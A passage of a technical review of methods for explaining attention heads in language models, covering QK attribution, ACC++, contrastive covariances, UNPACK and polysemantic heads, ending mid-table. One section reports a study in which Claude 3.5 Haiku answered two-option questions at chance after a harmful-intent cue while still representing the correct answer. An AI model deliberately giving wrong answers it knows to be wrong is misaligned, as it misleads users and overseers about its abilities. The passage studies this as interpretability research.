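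Such mixing may be common. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured it in a language model with 33 million parameters, using a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features span several layers. On average, the strongest feature at an MLP neuron accounted for only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions. The dictionary and model are much smaller than those of Kamath and colleagues, so the figure may not apply to theirs. But it shows why an edge through an MLP layer can be valid for only one prompt. The new graphs explain attention better than the old ones do, but they explain MLP layers less cleanly.

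### Aunt Sally again

Kamath and colleagues traced the edges into the prediction on the "Aunt Sally" prompt and found that a small set of heads carries them from the earlier "Sally" token to the last token. The feature pairs behind these heads' scores suggest that the heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, they chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and changed the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys. They left the value vectors unchanged, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. When the researchers removed the features, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The effect therefore came from a change in where the heads attended, which the original graph could not show.

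The number of heads they needed to steer is evidence of redundancy. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to, which resembles the self-repair found in ablation experiments. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads so that those heads could not compensate, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect.

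The two-step circuit also requires an earlier head to record at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". The graph shows this step as edges from "Aunt" features on the first "Aunt" to "last token was Aunt" features on "Sally", and nearly all the strong edges pass through the same few heads. These heads' scores came mainly from a match between "first name" features at the query and "title before a name" features at the key, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr". A purely positional head would not need such a match. But the researchers ignored positional information in this analysis, so it is unclear how much the heads rely on the title and how much on its position directly before the name.

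The account from two-layer models therefore has the right structure, since one group of heads records something about the preceding word and a later group uses that record to choose what to copy. But the account is too narrow, because it requires the heads to match identical tokens. Here they match a category, "name of aunt or uncle", which would fit "Uncle Tom" as well as "Aunt Sally". If a text mentioned both, the heads would need some other match to choose between them.

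### Several matches in one score

One attention score can combine different matches. In a variant of the prompt, the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", and the model predicts "Sue". In the heads that copy the name, "Mary" features at the query match "token after 'Mary'" features at the key, which is the pair Luger and colleagues expect in an ordinary copying induction head. The "name of aunt or uncle" features at the query also match those at the key.

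The two matches hardly interact, since "Mary" at the query does not raise the score of "name of aunt or uncle" at the key. The query bias adds a third contribution, which gives the heads a general tendency to attend to names. The following example uses invented numbers to show how these contributions combine.

| Token at the key position | "Mary" match | Aunt-or-uncle match | Bias towards names | Score | Weight |
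|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sue" in "Aunt Mary Sue" | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.936 |
| "Jones" in "Mary Jones" | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.047 |
| "Sally" in "Aunt Sally" | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.017 |
| "sad" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so contributions that add in the score multiply in the weights. "Sue" gets almost all the attention because it has both matches. Without its aunt-or-uncle match, "Sue" would have the same score as "Jones", and its weight would fall to 0.42.

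Kamath and colleagues conclude that the grid of contributions has a rank of at least 2. If a single property on each side produced the whole match, the grid would have rank 1, and every row would be a multiple of every other row. With 4 and 3 as the two main terms, the two cross terms would then have to multiply to 12, so they could not both be near zero. The heads must therefore make at least two separate comparisons. The researchers call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, because other pairs also contribute to the score. Saying that "this head looks for the token after an earlier copy" may describe a real contribution but leave out much of the score.

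### How the model finds the right option

For the question about the end of World War II, the researchers had suspected that heads at the last position attend to the tokens of "1945" because those tokens carry a "correct answer" feature. The heads would then read the letter "B" from those tokens, where the model had already copied it.

The QK attributions are consistent with this account. In the heads that carry the letter, the query bias matches the "correct answer" features, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. Query features that are active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question also match them, which strengthens the tendency. Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, in the keys only, and in further runs strengthened them on option A or option C. The model's answer changed with the steering, and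 they regard this as confirming the mechanism.

Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, had already used the match between queries and keys to score the options in multiple-choice questions. They proposed this score as a better measure of a model's knowledge than the letter it outputs, because a model may encode the right answer but fail to follow the format. The score can show which option a head scores highest, and QK attribution also shows which features are responsible.

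Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes a larger test of these heads. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. They then added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing.

The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, so the model still usually represented which option was correct, but the heads' attention had changed. Features that detect harm at the key interacted with a feature at the query that is active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative, and this interaction lowers the attention score. In one of these heads, it was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs, while the refusal feature hardly interacted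 with the "correct answer" features.

When the researchers suppressed the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result. This is stronger evidence than a single prompt can offer, because an intervention based on one feature pair worked across a set of questions. Interventions on the keys gave less clear results. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the answer, but strengthening it on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that several features may detect harm together, and notes that the refusal feature also interacts with unexplained error terms.

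"Correct answer" features may be only part of how models answer such questions. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that they cannot be the only main mechanism, because in some prompts the last tokens of an option cannot encode whether that option is correct. For example, if a prompt listed the options before the question, the options' tokens would contain no information about the question, because attention only reaches backwards. The post also reports evidence that models use a similar mechanism whether or not these tokens can encode correctness. This is consistent with the steering results for the question about World War II, where the question comes first, but it is a reason not to extend those results to every multiple-choice prompt.

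### Opposites in French

In the French prompt, where the model gives "grand" (big) as the opposite of "petit" (small), the head loadings show that a limited set of heads carries the edges from smallness to largeness. The QK attributions suggest why these heads don't act every time "petit" appears. The heads' attention scores depend partly on "opposite" features at the query, which the rest of the sentence activates, and partly on "adjective" features at the key.

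When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, the model became much less likely to predict "grand". It instead predicted "petit" and words with similar meanings, such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. The model still had the information about smallness but no longer reversed it. This supports the claim that the request for an opposite works by directing attention. The change from small to large happens in the OV circuit, and the experiment does not show how the weights there reverse a meaning.

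### Is a banana yellow?

In the last and most surprising case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question.

The researchers traced the "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" back to a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features got strong input from the "banana" token, and nothing in the banana features explained why the results differed. They differed because one set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the information when the colour was yellow, and another set, the discordance heads, carried it when the colour was red. A graph that adds up all the heads in an edge would hide this difference.

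The pairs of features explain which heads become active. The query is the colour word and the key is "banana". In the concordance heads, the pair yellow and banana raises the attention score, and the pair red and banana lowers it. In the discordance heads, the signs are reversed. The QK circuit in each set of heads therefore compares the two words, which determines whether the heads attend to "banana". The OV circuit then turns the information at "banana" into a signal that the statement is plausible or implausible.

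To test this, the researchers took the question about yellow and changed only the queries of these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one concordance or discordance head could also reverse the answer. Changing a "No" to a "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing a "Yes" to a "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest this may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

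The same heads also check sums. The model accepts 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23. The concordance heads attend more from "23" to the second number when the sum is right, and the discordance heads do so when it is wrong. The query features involved represent numbers at intervals of 5, which match the 5 and conflict with the 6. The model seems to check one property of the sum, the distance from 18 to 23, and again there was no clear sign that it first worked out the answer.

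The eigenvalues of W_QK support this account and do not depend on the dictionary. They tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Positive eigenvalues are a sign of matching, as they were in the induction heads of the two-layer model. The absence of a feature for an intermediate answer is weaker evidence, because the dictionary could have missed it. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and do not know how many kinds of property these heads can compare.

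### Scores without the competition between them

QK attribution explains a score, but the model uses the attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other positions. In the example with invented numbers, "Sue" has a weight of 0.936. If the text also mentioned an "Aunt Mary Lou" with the same score of 8, the weight of "Sue" would fall to 0.48, although its list of pairs would be unchanged. Luger and colleagues give the related case of a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind if not. Such a head only needs to score the first kind higher, and examining one query and one key does not reveal this rule.

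The size of a term can be misleading, because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. In the basic formula, every term with the key's bias is the same for all key positions, apart from differences in normalisation, so such a term can be the largest on the list and have no effect on attention. A term with the query's bias and a key feature does have an effect, because the feature is active at some positions and not at others.

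A researcher can avoid part of this problem by comparing two positions. Under softmax, the natural logarithm of the ratio between their weights equals the difference between their scores, and this difference divides into pairs of features just as a single score does. "Sue" has about 20 times the weight of "Jones", so their scores differ by about 3, the natural logarithm of 20, and this difference comes entirely from the aunt-or-uncle match. The researcher must still choose the right competing position. Kamath and colleagues calculate the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but have no automatic way to find the important cases in which one position loses attention because of another.

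This matters for induction because the heads Saanum and Schulz studied differed in which of several fitting earlier positions they attended to. A list of feature pairs for the position a head attended to would not be enough to explain why it attended there rather than to the others.

### Positions and errors

Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their positions. In effect, W_QK is a different matrix for each distance between the two tokens. The score can still be multiplied out for any given distance, but the same two features may contribute 3 when they are one token apart and 1 when they are fifty apart. Even the term with both biases changes with distance. No feature in the residual stream accounts for this effect of distance, so a list of features can omit the main reason a head attends to the previous token. Kamath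 and colleagues say their approach extends to the common types of attention, but they present only the basic version.

The error terms hide causes because they can contribute to the score. Their share of the score can be larger than their share of each vector, since the score multiplies two vectors. If the features captured 90% of each vector and the error was the remaining 10%, pairs without errors would account for only 81% of the score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which splits scores by groups of directions instead, also reports how much of each score remains unexplained.

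Errors can also hide earlier causes. In the question about World War II, the "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the year the war ended and from features on the words of the question. The researchers could not trace these features further back because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. They can therefore explain how the model finds the option marked as correct, but not how it decides which option to mark.

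### A few prompts and one model

All five cases come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Kamath and colleagues do not estimate how often the method succeeds on prompts they did not select. They name each head after its role on one prompt, but do not expect that to be its only role elsewhere. The answer-selection heads also do things other than choose options on general text. Steering a feature to a strongly negative value may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, which would weaken the steering results as evidence.

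Luger and colleagues give an example in which the pairs were correct but incomplete. The tokeniser splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. In individual examples, the leading pair was a feature for "1" at the key and a feature for the three digits at the query. This fits a head that responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit the pairs had not shown.

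In another example, they tested a pair by changing the text instead of steering a feature. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. The leading pair was an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambia feature that an earlier head had written at the key. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, so the head seems to respond to a mismatch between places. But when they substituted the other African countries, the median weight was only 0.27. Most of these countries also differ from Zambia, so the mismatch explains only part of the original weight.

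Other researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. They can use the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. However, the attention nodes in those graphs are trained units called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), so a pair of features that explains a unit's score does not directly explain the score of any original head.

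## Finding what a head responds to without a pre-trained feature dictionary

QK attribution depends on an autoencoder trained on the residual stream, which makes reconstruction errors and can split one concept across multiple features. Several methods published between 2024 and 2026 start from the head's own queries and keys instead, so they need no dictionary of the whole stream. They differ in what they count as a cause of attention.

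### The directions a head compares

A singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the matrix W_QK as a sum of simple parts:

W_QK = Σ_r σ_r u_r v_rᵀ.

The vectors u_r are perpendicular directions of length one on the query side, the vectors v_r are the same on the key side, and σ_r is the strength of the match between them. The attention score then becomes

x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σ_r σ_r (u_r · x_q)(v_r · x_k).

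Each query direction interacts with only one key direction. A head of size 64 therefore has at most 64 terms to examine, instead of thousands of feature pairs. The sum is exact and requires no training.

There is some evidence that these directions are meaningful, though the algebra doesn't guarantee it. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied the signals between heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task and found that they very often use only a few singular directions. In toy models where a head has to attend to specific pairs of features, the top singular directions line up with the most important pair.

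The SVD's directions would be uninformative for the induction head from "Aunt Sally smiled Aunt". The head matches each of its three words with the same strength, so all three singular values are equal. Any rotation of the three directions is then an equally valid decomposition, and the SVD could return three mixtures of "Aunt", "Sally" and "smiled" instead of one direction for each word. Trained heads rarely have exactly equal singular values, but a head that treats many tokens alike could have nearly equal ones.

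### The signal a head cannot do without

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) uses the SVD to look for what caused a head to attend to a particular token. Its method, attention-causal communication (ACC), searches for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest set of directions such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written in those directions.

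A score alone cannot settle this, because softmax makes the positions compete. The method therefore replaces the score with relative attention, which Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a conference poster, define as the score of a position minus the average score of all the others:

c(q,k) = s(q,k) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} s(q,j),

where n is the number of positions the head can attend to. Adding the same amount to every score leaves c unchanged, as it leaves the weights unchanged. And because c is linear in the scores, it divides exactly among singular directions and among the components that wrote to the stream.

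Relative attention is positive whenever a position has more than an equal share of the attention, 1/n. A weight above 1/n means that the exponential of the position's score is above the average exponential, which is never smaller than the exponential of the average score. The position's score must therefore be above the average score.

However, a position can have high relative attention and still receive little attention weight. Suppose a position has a score of 8 and its three competitors have scores of 10, 0 and 0. Its relative attention is 8 − 10/3, or 4.67, but its weight is only 0.12. If the competitors each scored 3.33 instead, its relative attention would still be 4.67, but its weight would be 0.97. Relative attention is the same in both cases because the competitors' average score is the same, whereas the softmax weight depends mostly on the strongest competitor.

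ACC first picks the fewest singular directions whose terms add up to at least the total relative attention. Some terms are negative, so a few large positive ones can be enough. For example, if the terms are 6, 3, 1 and −2, the total is 8 and the first two exceed it. The method then divides the relative attention in these directions among the earlier components and again keeps the fewest that reach the total. Repeating the procedure for the heads among those components gives a circuit for a single prompt from one forward pass.

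The signals occupied very few dimensions, and changing them affected the models' performance. Franco and Crovella also found signals that direct attention to an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of weight but contributes little to the output. On the indirect object task, the signals came from the key side in GPT-2 small and from the query side in Gemma-2-2B.

### Replacing the linear stand-in with softmax

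Relative attention doesn't distinguish strong competing positions from weak ones, and ACC chooses directions and components separately. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) changed both in a successor called ACC++. In ACC++, a candidate signal is what one component writes in one singular direction. The method ranks these candidates by their effect on the actual attention weight, then removes them one by one, recomputing softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation. ACC++ does this separately for the query and the keys, and it removes each key-side candidate from every position at once.

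The ranking uses integrated gradients. It raises all scores from zero, where every position has the same weight, to their real values in 64 steps, adding up each candidate's effect along the way. This avoids the problem of saturation. In the four-token text, the match with "Aunt" gets credit for the full rise in the weight of "Sally" from 0.25 to 0.999, whereas the slope at the end point would credit it with only 0.008.

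ACC++ also handles rotary position embeddings more simply. It applies the rotation to the token vectors instead of to W_QK, so each head needs only one SVD rather than one for each distance between tokens. The drawback is that a singular direction then corresponds to different directions in the residual stream at different positions.

Franco and colleagues compared the average size of the circuits on several tasks.

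| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Gendered pronouns, Gemma-2-2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

Most of the remaining signals use a single singular direction. The smaller circuits overlapped with circuits from earlier patching studies about as well as the larger ones did, so many of the components ACC included were probably unnecessary. Removing the signals from the model often changed its performance on the indirect object task, even though the residual stream kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original. This result matters because the search only recomputes one head's attention and does not test the effect on the output.

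A small circuit can also be incomplete, because the method stops removing signals as soon as the weight falls below the threshold, and can therefore miss others that made the head attend. In the invented "Aunt Mary Sue" example, "Sue" had a weight of 0.936 because of a "Mary" match worth 4 points and an aunt-or-uncle match worth 3. For the indirect object task, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5/n, which is 0.625 for four positions. If each match is one candidate on the query side, integrated gradients assigns 0.34 to the aunt-or-uncle match and 0.33 to the "Mary" match. Removing the first lowers the weight to 0.49, so the search ends and the explanation omits the "Mary" match, although removing that match alone would have lowered the weight to 0.48.

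The threshold is a rule of thumb that Franco and colleagues based on a bend in the distribution of attention weights. A lower threshold produces larger circuits. The traces also stop at MLP layers, so if an MLP layer wrote the decisive signal, ACC++ identifies that layer but not what caused it to write it.

### What the signals mean

A singular direction has no label, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the pairs of tokens that activate it most. They then applied a lenient test, which a description passed if it fitted those pairs reliably better than random ones. On signals from 100 indirect object prompts, 63% of the descriptions passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three models.

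The descriptions did show that one head can attend to the right name for different reasons. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer, "Kelly", is the second of the two names. Four heads in GPT-2 small write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the last token, and the name mover 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the answer is the first of the two names, this signal would match the wrong name, and the same name mover instead relies on vaguer cues about tokens in parallel structures.

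Circuits in GPT-2 small therefore fell into two clear groups by the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M grouped by the wording of the prompt. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance, but this rests on only six pairs of languages.

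### Starting from a known property

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reverses the order of work. The researcher first names a property, such as belonging to the category that a question asks about, and then looks for the directions in which a head compares it. The method needs many examples of a query vector q with two kinds of key vector, k⁺ where the property matches the query and k⁻ where it does not. It computes

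ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ],

where E is the average over the examples. Everything that the two kinds of key have in common cancels out.

Suppose queries and keys each consist of two numbers, both 1 or −1, and we want to isolate the first. We split the query-key pairs into those whose first numbers match, where the product of those numbers is 1, and those whose first numbers differ, where it is −1. The second numbers agree in 80% of cases in both groups, so their product averages 0.6 in each. If the two numbers vary independently, the products of a first and a second number average zero. Subtracting the average products of the differing group from those of the matching group gives a matrix with 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so only the first number remains.

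An SVD of ΔC gives the directions for the property on each side. The number of dimensions the property takes up is the number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared size. In a toy task with two known properties, this method recovered the correct dimensions as long as the head had room for both. When the head didn't have enough room, it compressed the properties into shared directions, and the method could no longer separate them.

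The researchers then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One experiment used heads that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, the method found a single direction for each of five categories. Swapping the keys' components in the space spanned by these five directions moved much more attention from an item in the requested category to an item in another category than swapping five random dimensions did. But some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also respond to something else.

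In another experiment, a model read a list of what nine boxes held and then had to say which box contained a given object. A head can find the right box by the object's name, much as an induction head would, or by its position in the list. If the jam was listed second, for example, the head can look for the box that was also listed second. The method found separate directions for name and position. Position usually took up two or three dimensions, and the name nine or ten. Swapping either set between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

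The score is linear in the query, so the researchers could also split it into a part for place, a part for name and an unexplained remainder. But if the place and name directions overlap, the split depends on which set the researchers remove first.

The method's main limitation is that it can only find properties that someone has thought to test. It also imposes the researcher's idea of where one property ends and another begins. In the toy task, heads with enough dimensions split each property, which the researchers had defined as a unit, into smaller independent parts. The method does not trace which earlier components wrote the property, so it explains what a head compares but not how that information got there.

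### Dictionaries trained on the head itself

Researchers can also train a dictionary directly on a head's queries and keys. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) does this along with a sparse mask that limits which pairs of query and key features can interact. Anthropic's QK diagonalization (2025) aims for a stricter form, in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature. The result resembles an SVD, but the learned features do not have to be perpendicular and can outnumber the head's dimensions. This could help with heads that match many tokens equally strongly. Unlike an SVD, however, this method requires training a dictionary for the head and introduces some reconstruction error.

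### Dividing credit between queries, keys and values

The methods above explain attention separately from the content that a head moves. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, which covers both in one calculation. It treats every component as a lookup that selects among stored values. In an attention head, the scores select among the value vectors of earlier positions. In an MLP layer, each neuron's input weights are the key, its output weights are the value, and its activation is how strongly that value is selected.

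UNPACK holds all these selections fixed at the strengths recorded in one forward pass, as attribution graphs do with attention. It starts with each component's credit for a logit. It divides a head's credit among the positions that supplied the head's output, then splits each position's share equally between the query, the key and the value. Each third goes to the components that wrote that query, key or value, in proportion to their contributions, and the process repeats back to the embeddings. An MLP layer's values are fixed weights, so all its credit goes to the components that activated its neurons.

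Applied to the four-token text, with the logit of "Sally" as the credit to divide, the first round gives the following result.

| Part | Frozen attention | UNPACK | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 4.995 | 1.665 | 4.995 |
| Previous-token head | 0 | 1.665 | 3.745 |
| Last "Aunt" | 0 | 1.665 | 3.745 |

UNPACK credits the previous-token head, which methods that follow only value vectors would miss. But it divides credit equally among the query, key and value by convention, without measuring how much each contributes. At the first position in a text, for example, a head can attend only to that position, so the attention weight is 1 whatever the query and key contain, yet UNPACK would still assign them two thirds of the credit.

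Contributions that nearly cancel cause another difficulty. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 4, their shares of the total are 500% and −400%, and such numbers grow with every layer. UNPACK therefore limits how small the denominator can get, which changes the shares to 69% and −56%. These add up to only 14%, so most of the credit is lost at that step. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of input tokens was no better than chance without a limit, and that the results were stable over a wide range of limits.

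To check the method, they scored how strongly each component in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters affects later attention scores, then measured how much the models' predictions worsened when later attention layers could not read that component. Within a layer, the two measures had an average rank correlation between 0.72 and 0.86. They also tested GPT-2 small, where UNPACK recovered three known connections of the indirect object circuit and the route through which each one acts. For example, the S-inhibition heads provided the top-ranked input to the name movers' queries but only the tenth-ranked input to their keys.

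To compare methods of crediting input tokens, the researchers erased tokens from ordinary sentences in order of importance and measured how the probability of the predicted token changed. UNPACK scored 0.085 on this test, compared with 0.049 for CP-LRP, which blocks credit from passing through the attention pattern. But Information Flow Routes, which also takes attention weights as given, scored 0.084, so a method can score well on this test without crediting queries and keys.

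The indirect object task is a better test, because the second mention of a name should count against repeating it. Chen and colleagues measured how far this suppression cancels the credit a name would normally get for predicting itself. On their scale, 0 means the credit remains and 1 means suppression removes it. UNPACK scored 1.09, CP-LRP scored 0.67, and AttnLRP, which unlike CP-LRP passes credit through the attention pattern, scored 0.89. This fits the idea that value-only methods miss part of the mechanism, although CP-LRP still captured much of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to compare these numbers with.

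### Whether the methods agree

The methods answer different questions about the same act of attention.

| Method | What counts as a cause | What the researcher has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | Signals that add up to the relative attention | Nothing beyond the prompt |
| ACC++ | Signals whose removal lowers the weight below a threshold | The threshold |
| Contrastive covariances | A chosen property that the query and key share | Many examples with and without a match |
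| UNPACK | Everything that contributed to the score | The split between query, key and value |

ACC++ and UNPACK both study the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, though neither paper refers to the other's method. ACC++ finds that head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes a signal at the last token that affects where name mover 9.9 attends. UNPACK likewise finds that S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries. Both results match the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching. Only ACC++ describes the signal and shows that it changes with the order of the names.

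Their results can differ for components that are active on every prompt. UNPACK gives high credit to first-layer heads whether or not a name repeats, and Chen and colleagues left these heads out when they ranked the known connections. Although UNPACK is meant to work from a single forward pass, they could identify these heads as irrelevant to the task only by also running matched prompts without a repeated name. In those prompts, components of the known circuit appeared less often among the inputs, while first-layer components appeared as often as before.

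Part of the reason may be how UNPACK divides a score. Suppose a position scores 8, with 3 points from a match and 5 points that one component adds at every position. UNPACK gives that component five eighths of the credit for the key, although the 5 points have no effect on the attention weights. ACC and ACC++ give it none, because they count only what raises a position's score above those of other positions.

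## Whether the single attention head is the right unit to explain

Most methods for explaining attention describe one head, such as which features it compares or which signals make it attend. Such a description is most useful if the head has only one job and no other head shares it. But a head may have several unrelated jobs, which researchers call polysemanticity. Several heads may also share one job so that no single head shows all of it, which researchers call attention superposition. Even when a head has only one job, that job may need many dimensions at once, so that no short list of directions describes it.

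In their work on HeadVis, Luger and colleagues distinguish between a head that does several unrelated jobs, a job shared by several heads, and a job that is complicated in itself. Splitting a head can separate unrelated jobs, and examining several heads together can reveal a shared one, but neither makes a complicated job simpler.

### How a head keeps several jobs apart

A neuron in an MLP layer always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Suppose a neuron is active on both years and long words, and adds (3, 3) in either case. Later layers cannot distinguish the two from this neuron alone. Doing so requires at least one other neuron that responds differently to years and long words, so the information is spread over several neurons. A polysemantic neuron whose meanings the model can distinguish therefore always involves superposition.

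A head of size 64 can write in up to 64 independent directions. Using two of them, it might add (3, 0) after attending within a year and (0, 3) after attending within a long word. A later component that reads only the first number then receives information about years but not long words, without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition, and that a method for decomposing heads must handle both cases.

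### Three jobs in one head

Their clearest example is a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had studied how this head helps the model measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it also attends between the two tokens of a year, from "776" to "1", and between the parts of a long word, from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours covered most of the examples they examined.

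The head's three behaviours could all be one job, such as returning to the start of the current line, number or word. To check whether the head treats them differently, the researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to its queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. This makes a single job less likely but does not rule it out, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect the attention score.

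A stronger test would be to build three heads, each doing one of the jobs, and check that their outputs add up to the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this experiment but have not run it. Each new head would need somewhere to put its attention when its job does not arise, such as a start token with a small value vector.

Even a successful split would not fully explain each job. This head's strong attention within years stops at 1986, although the tokeniser splits 1987 to 1999 in the same way. Luger and colleagues do not explain the cut-off. They had already separated the head's handling of years from its other jobs, so those jobs are not the obstacle.

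### One broad job or many narrow ones

The answer-selection head, which helps Claude Haiku 3.5 find the right letter in a multiple-choice question, is harder to classify. None of the ordinary texts that activated it most contained such a question. PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters, so it gave no evidence that the head has separate functions.

Luger and colleagues then examined feature pairs on several kinds of text, including sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. The key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit copied the information stored at the attended token, much as an induction head does. But the features differed across kinds of text. The query feature for multiple choice, for instance, never appeared together with the key feature for sentiment.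 The head could therefore have one general function, or many narrow functions that follow the same pattern.

The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that produced similar key vectors. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in a wider range of contexts. These features were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, so the head gives similar key vectors to features that the rest of the model represents separately. They found the same pattern for queries. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

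This supports the researchers' best guess, that the answer-selection head has one job. However, they examined only a handful of examples and do not have a description precise enough to test on new text. They also suspect that the job may need many dimensions. The evidence from the keys does not show this, because a head could give every kind of relevant content the same key vector and match it with one dimension. The head's output is a better reason to suspect it, because the head has to copy letters, sentiment labels and other content without mixing them up.

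### Attending to the odd one out

A third head, in the middle layers, attends mostly between places, people and teams. Its attention patterns did not reveal the rule it follows. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not to him from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues then wrote their own sentences and found that the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

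They tested this idea on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If attention were unrelated to location, this would happen about 20% of the time.

To find the mechanism, Luger and colleagues used the head's weights to compute a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, then subtracted each group's average. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the relationship. The head lowers the scores of the country's own cities rather than specifically matching foreign ones, and softmax gives the attention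 to what is left. They call this same-set suppression.

The rule predicts the head's behaviour better on these sentences than on ordinary text, where some examples do not involve places and others contain only places from one region. In the text about Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" to "a", but the word "a" is irrelevant. Luger and colleagues traced the Zambia feature at "a" to an earlier head, which attends from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and writes the feature there. This is K-composition, and it cannot be detected by looking only at the tokens the later head attends from and to.

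The researchers think they have isolated part of what this head does with places, but they do not know whether the remaining examples come from other functions or from a broader version of the same one. The three heads come from a single model, and Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head as a clean example, so these cases do not show how common each obstacle is. But other researchers have also found polysemantic heads, including successor heads that also handle acronyms and copying.

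### Whether several heads share one job

In an invented example of attention superposition, two heads attend from the last token of "Aunt Sally smiled Aunt". Head A copies the tokens it attends to with strength 5, and gives a weight of 0.6 to "Sally" and 0.4 to "smiled". Head B suppresses the tokens it attends to with strength 5, and gives 0.1 to "Sally", 0.4 to "smiled" and 0.5 to a start token whose value vector is zero.

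| | Logit of "Sally" | Logit of "smiled" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3.0 | +2.0 |
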